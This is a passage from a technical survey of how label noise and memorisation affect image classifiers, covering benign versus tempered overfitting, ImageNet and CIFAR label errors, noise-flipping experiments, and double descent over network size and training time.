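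There is less evidence about errors in the training labels, which are the ones a network fits. *Confident Learning* (2019) applied the flagging method to ImageNet's training data and reports better accuracy from networks trained on the cleaned version. That suggests the wrong labels do some harm, but it does not give a training-set error rate to compare with the 12%. The validation rate may not hold for the training set, because *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes systematic differences between the two sets.

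ImageNet's errors also follow patterns, which makes the harm harder to see. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 trained networks on the validation images whose labels the workers had corrected. The networks that agreed most often with the original, wrong labels agreed least often with the corrected ones, although correcting the labels did not change how the networks ranked overall. If the same mistake recurs in the training and validation sets, a network can learn to repeat it without losing validation accuracy, because the wrong validation labels count the mistake as correct.

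Newer models may show the same pattern. When Volkov and colleagues switched to their new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained image classifiers and by 5–6% for multimodal language models. Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, which now counts any valid label as correct. But this leniency applies to both kinds of model, so the larger gain for the multimodal models suggests that the conventional classifiers had learned ImageNet's labelling quirks.

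### What curation leaves out

CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels partly because its makers threw out images that were hard to label. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, gives a simple model of this. S people label an image independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If one person would choose class y with probability P(y), all S choose it with probability P(y)^S. Among accepted images, the label is therefore y with probability

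P(y)^S / (sum of P(c)^S over all classes c).

If a single person labels an image that 80% of people would call a cat and 20% a dog, it enters the dataset labelled "dog" one time in five. If three people label it and it is kept only when they all agree, it enters the dataset 52% of the time, and in 1.5% of those cases it is labelled "dog". With five labellers, the figures are 33% and 0.1%. An image that 99% of people would call a cat is still kept 97% of the time with three labellers. Curation therefore reduces the number of wrong labels and also raises the share of easy images. The test set goes through the same process, so a network is rarely tested on images that people disagree about.

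The history of CIFAR-10 roughly fits this model. The student labellers were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and they were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. The dataset's creator, Alex Krizhevsky, then checked every label. Later, about 50 people relabelled each of the 10,000 test images for a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Almost half of the images got unanimous labels, and more than three-quarters had at most two dissenters. However, *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) points out that there is no record of how many people labelled each image originally, or whether they all had to agree.

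Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many weight settings, giving more influence to the settings that fit the data well. In practice they predict better if one exaggerates how strongly the data favour those settings, although in theory no exaggeration should be necessary. Aitchison was trying to explain this discrepancy. Curation would explain it, because several people agreed on each accepted label, which makes the label stronger evidence than one person's judgement.

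Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, in which around 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. The exaggeration cut test error to about a third on the high-agreement galaxies but changed it by only about 20% on the random ones. Trusting each label heavily therefore helps much more when the labels are curated. The result bears only indirectly on benign overfitting, because the experiment did not vary whether the networks interpolated, and the high-agreement galaxies were also easier to classify.

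### CIFAR-10 against ImageNet

ImageNet's makers also required several workers to agree on an image, and Aitchison counts the dataset as curated. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that these workers judged only whether an image contained one proposed object, and were told to ignore everything else in it. This is a weaker test than CIFAR-10's, whose labellers had to reject any image with two about equally prominent objects. A photograph of a crowded workbench would fail CIFAR-10's test, but it can enter ImageNet as "hammer". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) shows one such image, which also contains a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit.

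*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds that around 16% of ImageNet validation images have more than one valid label, according to one set of revised labels, and cites an earlier estimate of 30% from a sample of 1,000 images. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%. These images act like label noise for a classifier that must give one answer, even if nobody made a mistake. If a third of the images had two valid labels and the dataset's makers had picked one by coin toss, no classifier could get below about 17% error. The real limit is presumably lower, because one label is often more likely to be chosen than the other.

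Long training also affects networks differently on the two datasets. Wen and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and it interpolated the training set without losing validation accuracy. The ImageNet network that peaked midway through its 500 epochs was ResNet50, which has 50 layers. *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, an alternative version of their paper, reports a similar problem with a 101-layer ResNet, whose validation loss rose during 160 epochs of training.

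There were signs of this in the original random-label paper. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they recorded Inception V3's best test accuracy during training as well as its final one. These runs used the true labels, with no data augmentation or dropout:

| Weight decay | Final training accuracy | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Drop |
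|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90.60% | 72.57% | 67.18% | 5.39 points |
| No | 99.53% | 63.16% | 59.80% | 3.36 points |

Zhang and colleagues chose the best epoch using the same images they report accuracy on, which slightly inflates that epoch's accuracy. But with 50,000 images, this is unlikely to explain drops this large. So on ImageNet, even the claim that accuracy doesn't fall as the network fits more examples is false for these training set-ups.

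It is less clear that wrong labels caused the drops. The network with weight decay lost more accuracy, even though it fitted less of the training set. At the end of training, its predictions still disagreed with about 120,000 training labels. If between 6% and 12% of ImageNet's training labels are wrong, those 120,000 could include most of the mislabelled images. The drop from the best epoch to the last shows that longer training reduced accuracy, but it doesn't by itself show which examples were responsible.

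Wen and colleagues blame label noise combined with a low ratio of parameters to examples. Their networks have roughly ten million parameters, which is about 200 for each CIFAR-10 training image but only about eight for each ImageNet one. In their theorem about linear classifiers, a fixed ratio does lasting harm only if some labels are wrong. The ratio can't be the whole explanation for neural networks either, because ResNet18's test accuracy also peaked and then declined on CIFAR-10 once they had added wrong labels. They acknowledge that it is unclear how a parameter count in a linear model translates to a neural network.

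The two experiments differ in other ways too. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and about a quarter as many images per class. On CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues used weight decay five times as strong and reduced the learning rate on a different schedule. Any of these differences could affect how a network behaves late in training.

Their self-training experiment tests the label-noise explanation more directly. They trained a ResNet101 on ImageNet for 89 epochs, then continued training two copies of it. One copy kept using all the training images. For the other, they repeatedly dropped images whose label was not among the network's top five predictions. The first copy's validation accuracy fell, while the second's ended higher than it started. The decline therefore depends on the examples that are hardest for the network to fit, not on extra training time alone.

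The experiment is also weak evidence against multiple valid labels being the main cause. If a photograph shows both a hammer and a screwdriver, a good network will usually have both among its five guesses, so the image stays in the training set whichever label it has. The filter is more likely to remove images with completely wrong labels. But it also removes unusual images with correct labels, and without the hardest examples the network has less to learn, which by itself would steady the curve. A better control would drop equally hard images whose labels are known to be right. Scoring the best and last epochs against annotations that list every valid class could also help separate mistakes from multiple valid labels.

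### Why a perfect fit can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on many datasets a model has to memorise individual labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. This is because large classes are made up of many smaller groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles and distances. A few groups are common and many are rare (the "long tail"), so a training set contains many examples that are the only one of their kind.

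The mango records might contain only one dark green but very soft mango, labelled "good". A classifier that doesn't fit this label will misjudge every later mango of that kind. Fitting it raises accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point if one mango in 1,000 is of that kind, but by practically nothing if only one in a million is. The shopper can't tell from one record how common the kind is, and so has to fit every such label to avoid missing the useful ones.

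Feldman turns this into a bound. For correctly labelled data,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the average frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once among the n training examples. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on those examples instead of memorising them gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the lowest achievable error of about 15%. But if hardly any groups have a frequency near 1/n, not memorising adds almost no error.

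Memorising a wrong label can be harmful or reasonable, depending on whether similar examples reveal the mistake. Suppose the copyist flips the verdict on a mango that closely resembles 50 others on record. Those 50 show what the verdict should have been, so fitting the flipped label gains nothing and may spoil predictions for similar mangoes. If the copyist flips the verdict on the lone green mango, nothing else on record reveals the mistake. The shopper should still trust that verdict, because recorded verdicts are right 80% of the time, and will occasionally be wrong. Feldman's extension to noisy labels multiplies the extra error from ignoring a lone example by the probability that its label is right minus the probability that it is wrong, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the copyist's records.

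Feldman assumes that in most benchmarks the mislabelled examples are mainly unusual ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, suggests that difficult images do contain many label errors. About half of the benchmark's images come from ImageNet. In an earlier relabelling, people had rejected every proposed class for 39% of the ImageNet-Hard images matched to it, compared with 6% across ImageNet's validation set. Some of this difference is automatic, because a network that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, which makes the image seem hard.

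Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They defined how far a network memorises a training example as

P(correct on the example | trained with it) − P(correct on the example | trained without it).

Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much training on an image changes a network's accuracy on that image. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), giving each network a random 70% of the images. For every image, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training image affected the prediction on each test image.

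About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual examples and ones that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the whole 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6, so the benefit of the useful images in the group outweighed any harm from the rest.

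In a more targeted experiment on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly improved the prediction on a particular test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, cut test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss was on the paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Most of these test images depended on one training image, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has thousands of them, they found only 35 such pairs.

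Some of the benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. The most strongly linked pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates split between its training and test sets. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker link, and in most of those the two images looked alike without coming from the same series.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments remove images entirely, so the network also loses whatever general features it would have learned from them. The results therefore measure the benefit of having these images more than the benefit of fitting them exactly. Feldman cites evidence from differentially private training, which keeps the images but limits how much any single one can influence the network. In one set of results, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a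 dataset of house numbers. But private training also adds random noise to the learning process, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by proposing that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* starts from the observation that large networks rarely show harmful overfitting on long-tailed data, although existing theory predicts it. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that some of the settings in which theorists have proved memorisation necessary may not resemble typical datasets.

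Even if the long-tail argument is right, it supports a different conclusion from strict benign overfitting. Feldman and Zhang say memorisation works because the data are "long-tailed and mostly noiseless", so an odd-looking label is usually correct. Feldman notes that fitting every example may no longer be the best strategy when labels are noisy.

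## Experiments that add wrong labels on purpose

The strict claim of benign overfitting is about noisy data, which is simplest to get by corrupting a clean dataset. An experimenter who flips 20% of the training labels knows which ones are wrong and can check that a network has fitted them. The test labels stay correct, so the experimenter can measure clean test error directly. On an easy task, such as telling animals from vehicles, the lowest achievable clean error is close to zero. Repeating the experiment with more training data shows whether the network's error falls toward that minimum.

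### How to read a noise profile

A noise profile plots clean test error against the share of corrupted labels, usually with one curve for each training-set size. In a two-class task, the curves run from 0% to 50% of labels flipped. At 0%, the error reflects only the difficulty of the task, and the rise from there shows how much error the wrong labels add. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so every method can only guess.

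The table gives profiles for three neighbour-voting rules on the mango task, assuming that all the voters share the new mango's true quality.

| Labels flipped | Clean error, 1 neighbour | Clean error, 5 neighbours | Clean error, 25 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

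Even when the number of voters grows with the data, which makes the rule benign in the limit, its error curve for any finite training set bends upwards at high flip rates. One such curve therefore doesn't prove that overfitting is tempered. Distinguishing tempered from benign overfitting requires checking whether the error at a fixed flip rate keeps falling as the training set grows. For a tempered method, it levels off above zero.

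### Networks that fit every flipped label

Mallinar and colleagues sorted eight of the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles and flipped up to half of the labels. They trained a Wide ResNet 28×10, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times the usual width, until it fitted every label, leaving out weight decay and dropout to make this easier. The training sets had 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 40,000 images. At every size, error on correctly labelled test images rose with the flip rate. As the training set grew, the curves of test error against flip rate converged on one that stayed well above zero.

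Mallinar and colleagues remark that their classification profiles all seem to approach lines with a slope of one, the same slope as the one-nearest-neighbour rule. At that slope, flipping 20% of the labels adds about 20 percentage points of clean error. A shortage of correct labels can't explain a rise that large. With 20% flipped, the largest training set still has 32,000 correct labels, more than the 25,000-image set has with none flipped.

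Mallinar and colleagues ruled out this alternative explanation in a second experiment. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten-dimensional space, and the correct label was the same for all of them, so a classifier that always gave the majority label would have had zero clean error. The researchers flipped some of the labels and trained a plain network, with layers of 1,024 units, on up to 360,000 examples. Even when only a small share of the labels was flipped, the interpolating networks failed to learn the constant answer. Because the correct label never varied, the errors must come from fitting the flipped labels. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper against strict benignity, although real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

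The pattern also appeared on the full ten-class CIFAR-10. It appeared again in a single run with a different convolutional network on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with other small images. With ten classes, the experimenters replaced each corrupted label with one of the nine wrong classes at random, so a benign profile would stay flat until 90% of the labels were wrong.

The slope of one applies to the networks and tasks in these experiments, not to all interpolating methods. In the earlier kernel experiments on MNIST, about 9% of the labels were wrong, but fitting them with a Laplacian kernel raised clean error by only about 0.3 points.

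That the extra error would stay above zero with unlimited data is an inference, because the data only cover an eightfold range, from 5,000 to 40,000 images. If the extra error shrank in proportion to n^(−0.05), where n is the number of images, it would fall from 20 points to 18 over that range, which would be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

The paper's kernel experiments show that results on moderately sized datasets can mislead. Its theory predicts that an interpolating Gaussian kernel eventually overfits catastrophically as the dataset grows, yet on MNIST, with up to 60,000 images, the overfitting looked tempered. On synthetic inputs with about 1,000 dimensions, it was still not catastrophic after a million examples. The networks' curves could be equally far from their limit. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are at most moderate in size, and leave open whether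 networks overfit benignly on some other tasks.

*Deep lifts* (2026) gives a theoretical upper bound on the error of networks drawn at random from those that fit corrupted regression data. When a constant share of the labels is corrupt, the bound stops shrinking at a level above zero. This is consistent with a plateau, but the true error could still go lower than the bound.

### Errors that copy the training noise

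In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal found that an interpolating network's mistakes on test images follow the pattern of the wrong training labels.

Suppose an experimenter takes CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images of each class, and relabels 1,500 of the training cats (30%) as dogs. Most training cats still have the right label, so the best classifier would label every recognisable test cat as a cat. A network that reproduces the wrong labels would label about 300 of the 1,000 test cats as dogs and treat the other nine classes much as before. Overall accuracy would fall by only three percentage points, but if the network also recognises all 1,000 test dogs, about 23% of the images it labels as dogs would be cats.

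Nakkiran and Bansal report the mirror image of this example. After they labelled 30% of the training dogs as cats, a ResNet trained to interpolation called roughly 30% of the test dogs cats. They also varied the share of one class that they relabelled as another, from 0% to 100%. The best predictor of the noisy labels would switch abruptly at 50%, from never making the substitution to always making it. The network's rate of substitution instead rose almost in step with the training rate. (Above 50%, copying the noise gives better clean accuracy than the "optimal" predictor. If 60% of the cats carry the label "dog", the copying network still gets 40% of test cats right, while the optimal predictor gets none.)

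Another experiment shows that a network can reproduce label noise that affects only part of a class. Images were labelled either "animal" or "object", and 30% of the cats were labelled "object", which made 3% of all labels wrong. A Wide ResNet that fitted these labels classified roughly 30% of test cats as objects and left other animals largely unaffected, even though the training labels did not identify which images were cats.

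To generalise this, Nakkiran and Bansal define a distinguishable feature as a division of the images into groups that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples. Cats, dogs and trucks form such groups for a ResNet. They conjecture that, within each group, an interpolating network predicts each label on test images about as often as that label appears in the training data. In symbols, if L(x) is the group, y the noisy label and f(x) the prediction, the pairs (L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y) have nearly the same distribution.

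If the conjecture holds, a network that recognises the true classes and fits labels flipped at rate p will have a clean error of about p. This would explain the slope of one. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for the one-nearest-neighbour rule and tested it on networks, kernel machines and decision trees. It remains unproved for networks, and its predictions depend on the model. A plain fully connected network did not confine the errors to cats, because it couldn't tell cats from dogs well enough even with correct labels. An early-stopped ResNet didn't copy the noise, because it had not fitted it.

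According to a related conjecture, two interpolating classifiers of the same kind, trained on separate samples, agree on test inputs about as often as either one matches the test labels. Comparing these two rates tests whether overfitting is benign, without needing clean labels. Suppose two nearest-neighbour classifiers for the mangoes are each trained on their own records, with 20% of the verdicts flipped. Each is wrong on a fifth of new mangoes, and their errors are independent, so they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their accuracy on noisy test labels is also 68%. Two benign classifiers would almost always agree but match only 80% of the noisy labels. If agreement is no higher than accuracy on noisy labels, the classifiers are reproducing noise from their training sets.

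### Other interpolating methods spread less noise

A method can fit wrong labels without repeating them on other inputs. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) compared five interpolating methods on a synthetic task where the excess risk can be calculated exactly. Each input had one feature with eight values, which determined the correct label, and 16 irrelevant random bits. The label was flipped with probability 20% for half of the feature's values and 10% for the other half, so the Bayes-optimal risk was 15%. Each method trained on 4,096 examples and fitted 99.9% of their labels.

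| Method | Excess risk, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| One nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 |

Memorise-and-smooth is an artificial method that returns the stored label for any input it has seen. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among the examples that share the relevant feature, which its designer has to specify. The random forest is more interesting because it is a standard method that doesn't require anyone to specify that feature. It combines the predictions of many decision trees, which removed nearly all of the harm seen with a single tree.

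Nikolaou explains the ranking by how much each method's prediction at a new input changes when the method trains on a fresh sample. A single tree's prediction often depends on which nearby label was flipped, while the forest's rarely does. The experiment shows that an interpolating method can come close to the optimum at one sample size, on a task with a single relevant feature, but it doesn't show that large networks do so on images.

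### The benefit of stopping early

The same network can look benign early in training and tempered at the end. Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to tell zeros from ones in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. When they stopped training early, at the best epoch chosen by cross-validation for each noise level and training-set size, clean error approached zero as the data grew, even with a sizeable share of wrong labels. When they trained to interpolation, clean error rose roughly linearly with the share of wrong labels, and more data didn't flatten the slope. Since the architecture and data were the same, the extra training accounts for the difference.

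They saw a similar contrast on MNIST, with a plain network trained to separate even digits from odd ones. After one epoch, its clean error fell towards zero as the training set grew from 1,000 to 60,000 images. After interpolation, the error stayed above zero. But an epoch on a larger set also includes more training. With batches of 256 images, it has 4 weight updates for 1,000 images and 235 for 60,000. The SVHN experiment is stronger evidence because they chose the stopping time separately for each training set size.

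In a small regression experiment, the correct output was always 1 and each training label was 1 plus random noise with variance 1, so the lowest possible squared error on noisy labels was also 1. The network's training and test errors first fell together, and the test error came close to 1. Once training error fell below 1, which is only possible if the network fits some of the noise, test error rose for the rest of training and levelled off above 1. It levelled off at a similar value for different training-set sizes.

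Wen and colleagues found the same rise and fall on the ten-class CIFAR-10. They randomly flipped 10% to 60% of the labels, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a ResNet18 for 200 epochs at each noise level. Validation accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, and the drop was steeper with more noise. Without added noise, the same kind of network had interpolated CIFAR-10 with no loss of validation accuracy, so adding wrong labels was enough to make late training harmful.

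A drop this clear from the best epoch to the last is good evidence against benign overfitting at that dataset size, though the drop may understate the excess risk. Wen and colleagues also report that the drop is smaller in wider networks.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) provide the most direct counter-evidence in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* They trained networks to separate 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, all correctly labelled, and added 1,400 photographs of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. In small or shallow networks, test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as training continued. Larger and deeper networks did best after fitting every random label, and early stopping brought no visible benefit.

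This test is lenient because the randomly labelled images were cars and the test set contained none. If networks reproduce label noise on new images of the kind that carried it, as Nakkiran and Bansal propose, the random labels should mostly affect new photographs of cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore also ran a version in which the randomly labelled images were cats and dogs. They report the same qualitative result, again with little deterioration after the larger networks had fitted all the labels. About 10% of the training labels would be wrong in that version, since half of the random labels are right by chance.

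This conflicts with the claim that fitting noise always makes a network worse than it was earlier in training. It conflicts less with tempered overfitting, which compares the network with the best possible predictor. With only 7,000 images, a network may still be learning useful features of cats and dogs while it fits the wrong labels. If those features help more than the wrong labels hurt, test error keeps falling. The experiments also differ from those of Wen and colleagues in the number of classes, the training method and the size of the dataset, so it is unclear which difference removed the late decline.

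A mathematical model in the same paper shows that a steadily falling test error proves little. In the model, most labels follow a simple linear rule, the rest are random, and a kernel machine learns from them gradually. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that, for one balance of the kernel's components, test error falls until the machine has fitted every label. No other kernel in the family they study reaches a lower test error, whenever training stops.

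Yet with 1.5 training examples per input dimension, their formula gives this best case a clean error of about 25% when 10% of the labels are random, and about 22% when none are. The random labels therefore raise the error by about three points, and stopping early removes none of that increase. The drop from best to last epoch would be zero, so it would not show any of the harm.

### High accuracy with mostly random labels

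Some results seem to show far greater tolerance of noise. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled image and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a convolutional network still classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. With 10 random labels per correct one, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% on CIFAR-10.

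These networks could not have interpolated their training data, because in the main experiments the random labels went to copies of the same images. Each MNIST image appeared 101 times, once with its correct label and 100 times with labels chosen at random. A network gives identical copies the same answer, so it can match only one of the competing labels. Even choosing the most frequent label for each image would match only about 15% of the labels. The results show that networks can learn from very noisy data without fitting the noise, which is closer to the many-neighbour vote than to benign overfitting.

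Rolnick and colleagues ran one comparison without repeated images, using 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST digits and other digits with random labels. Test accuracy was essentially the same. A network could in principle have fitted all of those labels, but the paper reports no training accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that interpolation was harmless.

The proposed explanation is that when training averages over a batch of images, random labels largely cancel out because they pull the weights in different directions, while correct labels pull consistently. This requires enough correct labels. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Larger batches also made training more robust to random labels, as the explanation predicts.

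The effect of random labels also depended on which images had them. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped about half as much. Adding randomly labeled images of pure noise caused no appreciable drop. These results fit the idea that wrong labels do the most harm to predictions on similar images, and they are another reason for caution about the experiment with the cars.

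### Human mistakes are less evenly spread

Most of these experiments flip labels at the same rate across a class or a whole dataset, but people make more mistakes on some images than on others. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) runs a more realistic test on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which are the CIFAR training sets relabelled by human annotators. It treats the noise as dependent on the individual image and reports that networks memorise these human errors too. Memorisation alone doesn't show how much the errors harm predictions on new images. Measuring that would require the clean test error at several dataset sizes.

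Uneven noise also changes which predictor is best. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of cats overall, but 60% of the cats photographed from behind. The predictor that best matches their labels would misclassify every cat photographed from behind, so its clean error would not be zero. The conversion between excess risk and clean error fails because it assumes the same flip rate for every image. More data labeled the same way would not correct the mistake, whether or not the network interpolates.

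## Experiments that vary network size and training time

Wen and colleagues found that wrong labels did less damage late in training when the network was wider. Researchers who varied size and training time over larger ranges often found double descent, in which test error falls at first, rises near the interpolation threshold, where the network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. The second fall shows that large interpolating networks predict better than networks near the threshold, but not that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

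### Double descent as networks grow

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) coined the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. Their simplest example is a network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights and computes N features of each image, so training adjusts only the output weights. They fitted this model to 10,000 MNIST digits by minimising squared error. When many solutions fitted the data perfectly, they chose the one whose output weights had the smallest norm.

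As the number of features N grew, test error first followed the classical U shape, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, the number of training images. At the peak, the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error dropped steeply and ended below the lowest point of the U. A Gaussian kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many features, did better than the classifier with any finite number of features.

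The peak arises because a model with as many features as examples generally has only one way to fit the data exactly. Features that have little to do with the digits must then account for whatever the other features don't explain, which can require enormous weights. Each additional feature makes more exact solutions possible, so the smallest weights that fit the data get smaller. Consistent with this, the overall size of the measured weights peaked at the threshold and shrank beyond it.

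Belkin and colleagues saw a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. The threshold was at about 40,000 weights (roughly 50 hidden units), or ten per image, because the network had to match ten output values for each image. A network with 20 hidden units has 15,910 weights, so it is overparameterised but below the threshold. They used the same count to estimate that interpolating ImageNet might take a billion weights. But Inception V3 had already fitted 99.5% of ImageNet's training labels with far fewer, so counting weights does not reliably locate the threshold in deep networks.

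*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. The paper hypothesizes that increasing this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise test error when the two are close. The paper counts an average training error of up to 10% as roughly zero, so if 20% of the labels are wrong, a network could meet that standard without fitting half of the wrong labels.

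In "Deep Double Descent" (2019), Nakkiran et al. trained ResNet18s of many widths for 4,000 epochs each, in some runs replacing a share of the training labels with random wrong ones. On CIFAR-10 with no added noise, test error levelled off as width approached the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell. Added noise turned the plateau into a peak, and more noise made the peak higher. It also moved the peak towards larger networks, because wrong labels take more capacity to fit. Data augmentation and extra training images moved the peak in the same direction.

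Noise is not necessary for a peak, however. Nakkiran and colleagues found one on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, and *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports one on the original CIFAR-10 with five-layer convolutional networks. Nakkiran and colleagues think the peak comes from a mismatch between the task and what the network can easily express. They imagine replacing random noise with a fixed scrambling rule too complicated for any of the networks to learn. The labels would then contain no randomness, but the same peak would appear.

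An experiment with voting suggests why the hump forms. At each width, Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18s, each on its own draw of 15% label noise, and combined their predictions by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold. Errors that depend on which labels happened to be wrong tend to cancel in a vote, so networks of that size make many such errors. Larger networks have many ways to fit the same labels, and training can find one that disturbs the other predictions less.

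Near the threshold, more training data can make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models on 4,000 sentence pairs and on 18,000. For some model sizes the larger training set gave worse translations, because a model that could easily fit the smaller set could barely fit the larger one. This matters for the strict claim of benign overfitting, which is about what happens as the data grow. A network of fixed size will eventually be unable to interpolate a growing set of noisy labels, so any test of the strict claim has to enlarge the network along with the data.

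### Whether the hump comes from changing two things at once

Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the peak in test error in these methods comes from how the experimenters added parameters.

Decision trees give the clearest example of how a peak in test error can depend on the way parameters are added. A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves, and a single tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples. To add parameters beyond that limit, Belkin and colleagues averaged a growing number of full-sized trees, so the horizontal axis of their graph counts leaves up to the limit and trees after it. Curth and colleagues got an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped curve when they varied only the number of leaves, and error fell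 steadily when they varied only the number of trees. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

The experimenters made a similar switch in boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. They added trees until the training error was about zero, then averaged several boosted models.

The switch is harder to see in linear regression, because the experimenters seem only to add features. Curth and colleagues prove that once there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combined features, where n is the number of examples. The method builds these combinations without using the labels. With 10,000 examples and 30,000 features, it still fits only 10,000 coefficients, and the surplus 20,000 features improve the combinations. By varying the number of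 fitted coefficients and the number of surplus features separately, they were able to place the peak away from the threshold and create curves with several peaks.

They then measured how many parameters each model effectively uses when it predicts on new inputs. This number stops growing once the model interpolates, and when they plotted test error against it, the curves were U-shaped. The larger models did predict better, but on this interpretation the improvement came from averaging or better features, not from extra capacity to fit labels.

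Curth and colleagues make this argument for trees, boosting and linear regression, and do not extend it to deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues used the same training procedure on both sides of the threshold when they widened a ResNet18. Belkin and colleagues' experiment with a small neural network is less clean, because they started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, but used random starting weights above it. The hump was still visible, though noisier, when they used random starting weights throughout.

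Wilson gives a related account, in which larger deep networks beyond the threshold reach a similar training error but can be more compressible. On both accounts, the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complicated the fitted model is.

### Double descent during training

A network's ability to fit labels also grows with training time, so a single large network can cross the threshold during training. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this in ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In the largest networks, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all the labels, and fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the labels by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In the smallest networks, test error fell throughout. The peak in test error appeared with three optimisers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule.

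*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar division by network size, also on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. Only convolutional networks wide enough to interpolate had a second descent within 4,000 epochs.

Label noise seems to matter more for the hump over training time than for the hump over network size. Nakkiran and colleagues found humps over size in several tasks with no added noise, including translation, but none over training time in those same tasks. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) offers an explanation from linear models, where a hump can appear when the labels are noisy and the model learns some features more slowly than others. Test error then rises while the model fits noise and falls later as it learns the slower features.

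### Comparing a network with its early-stopped self

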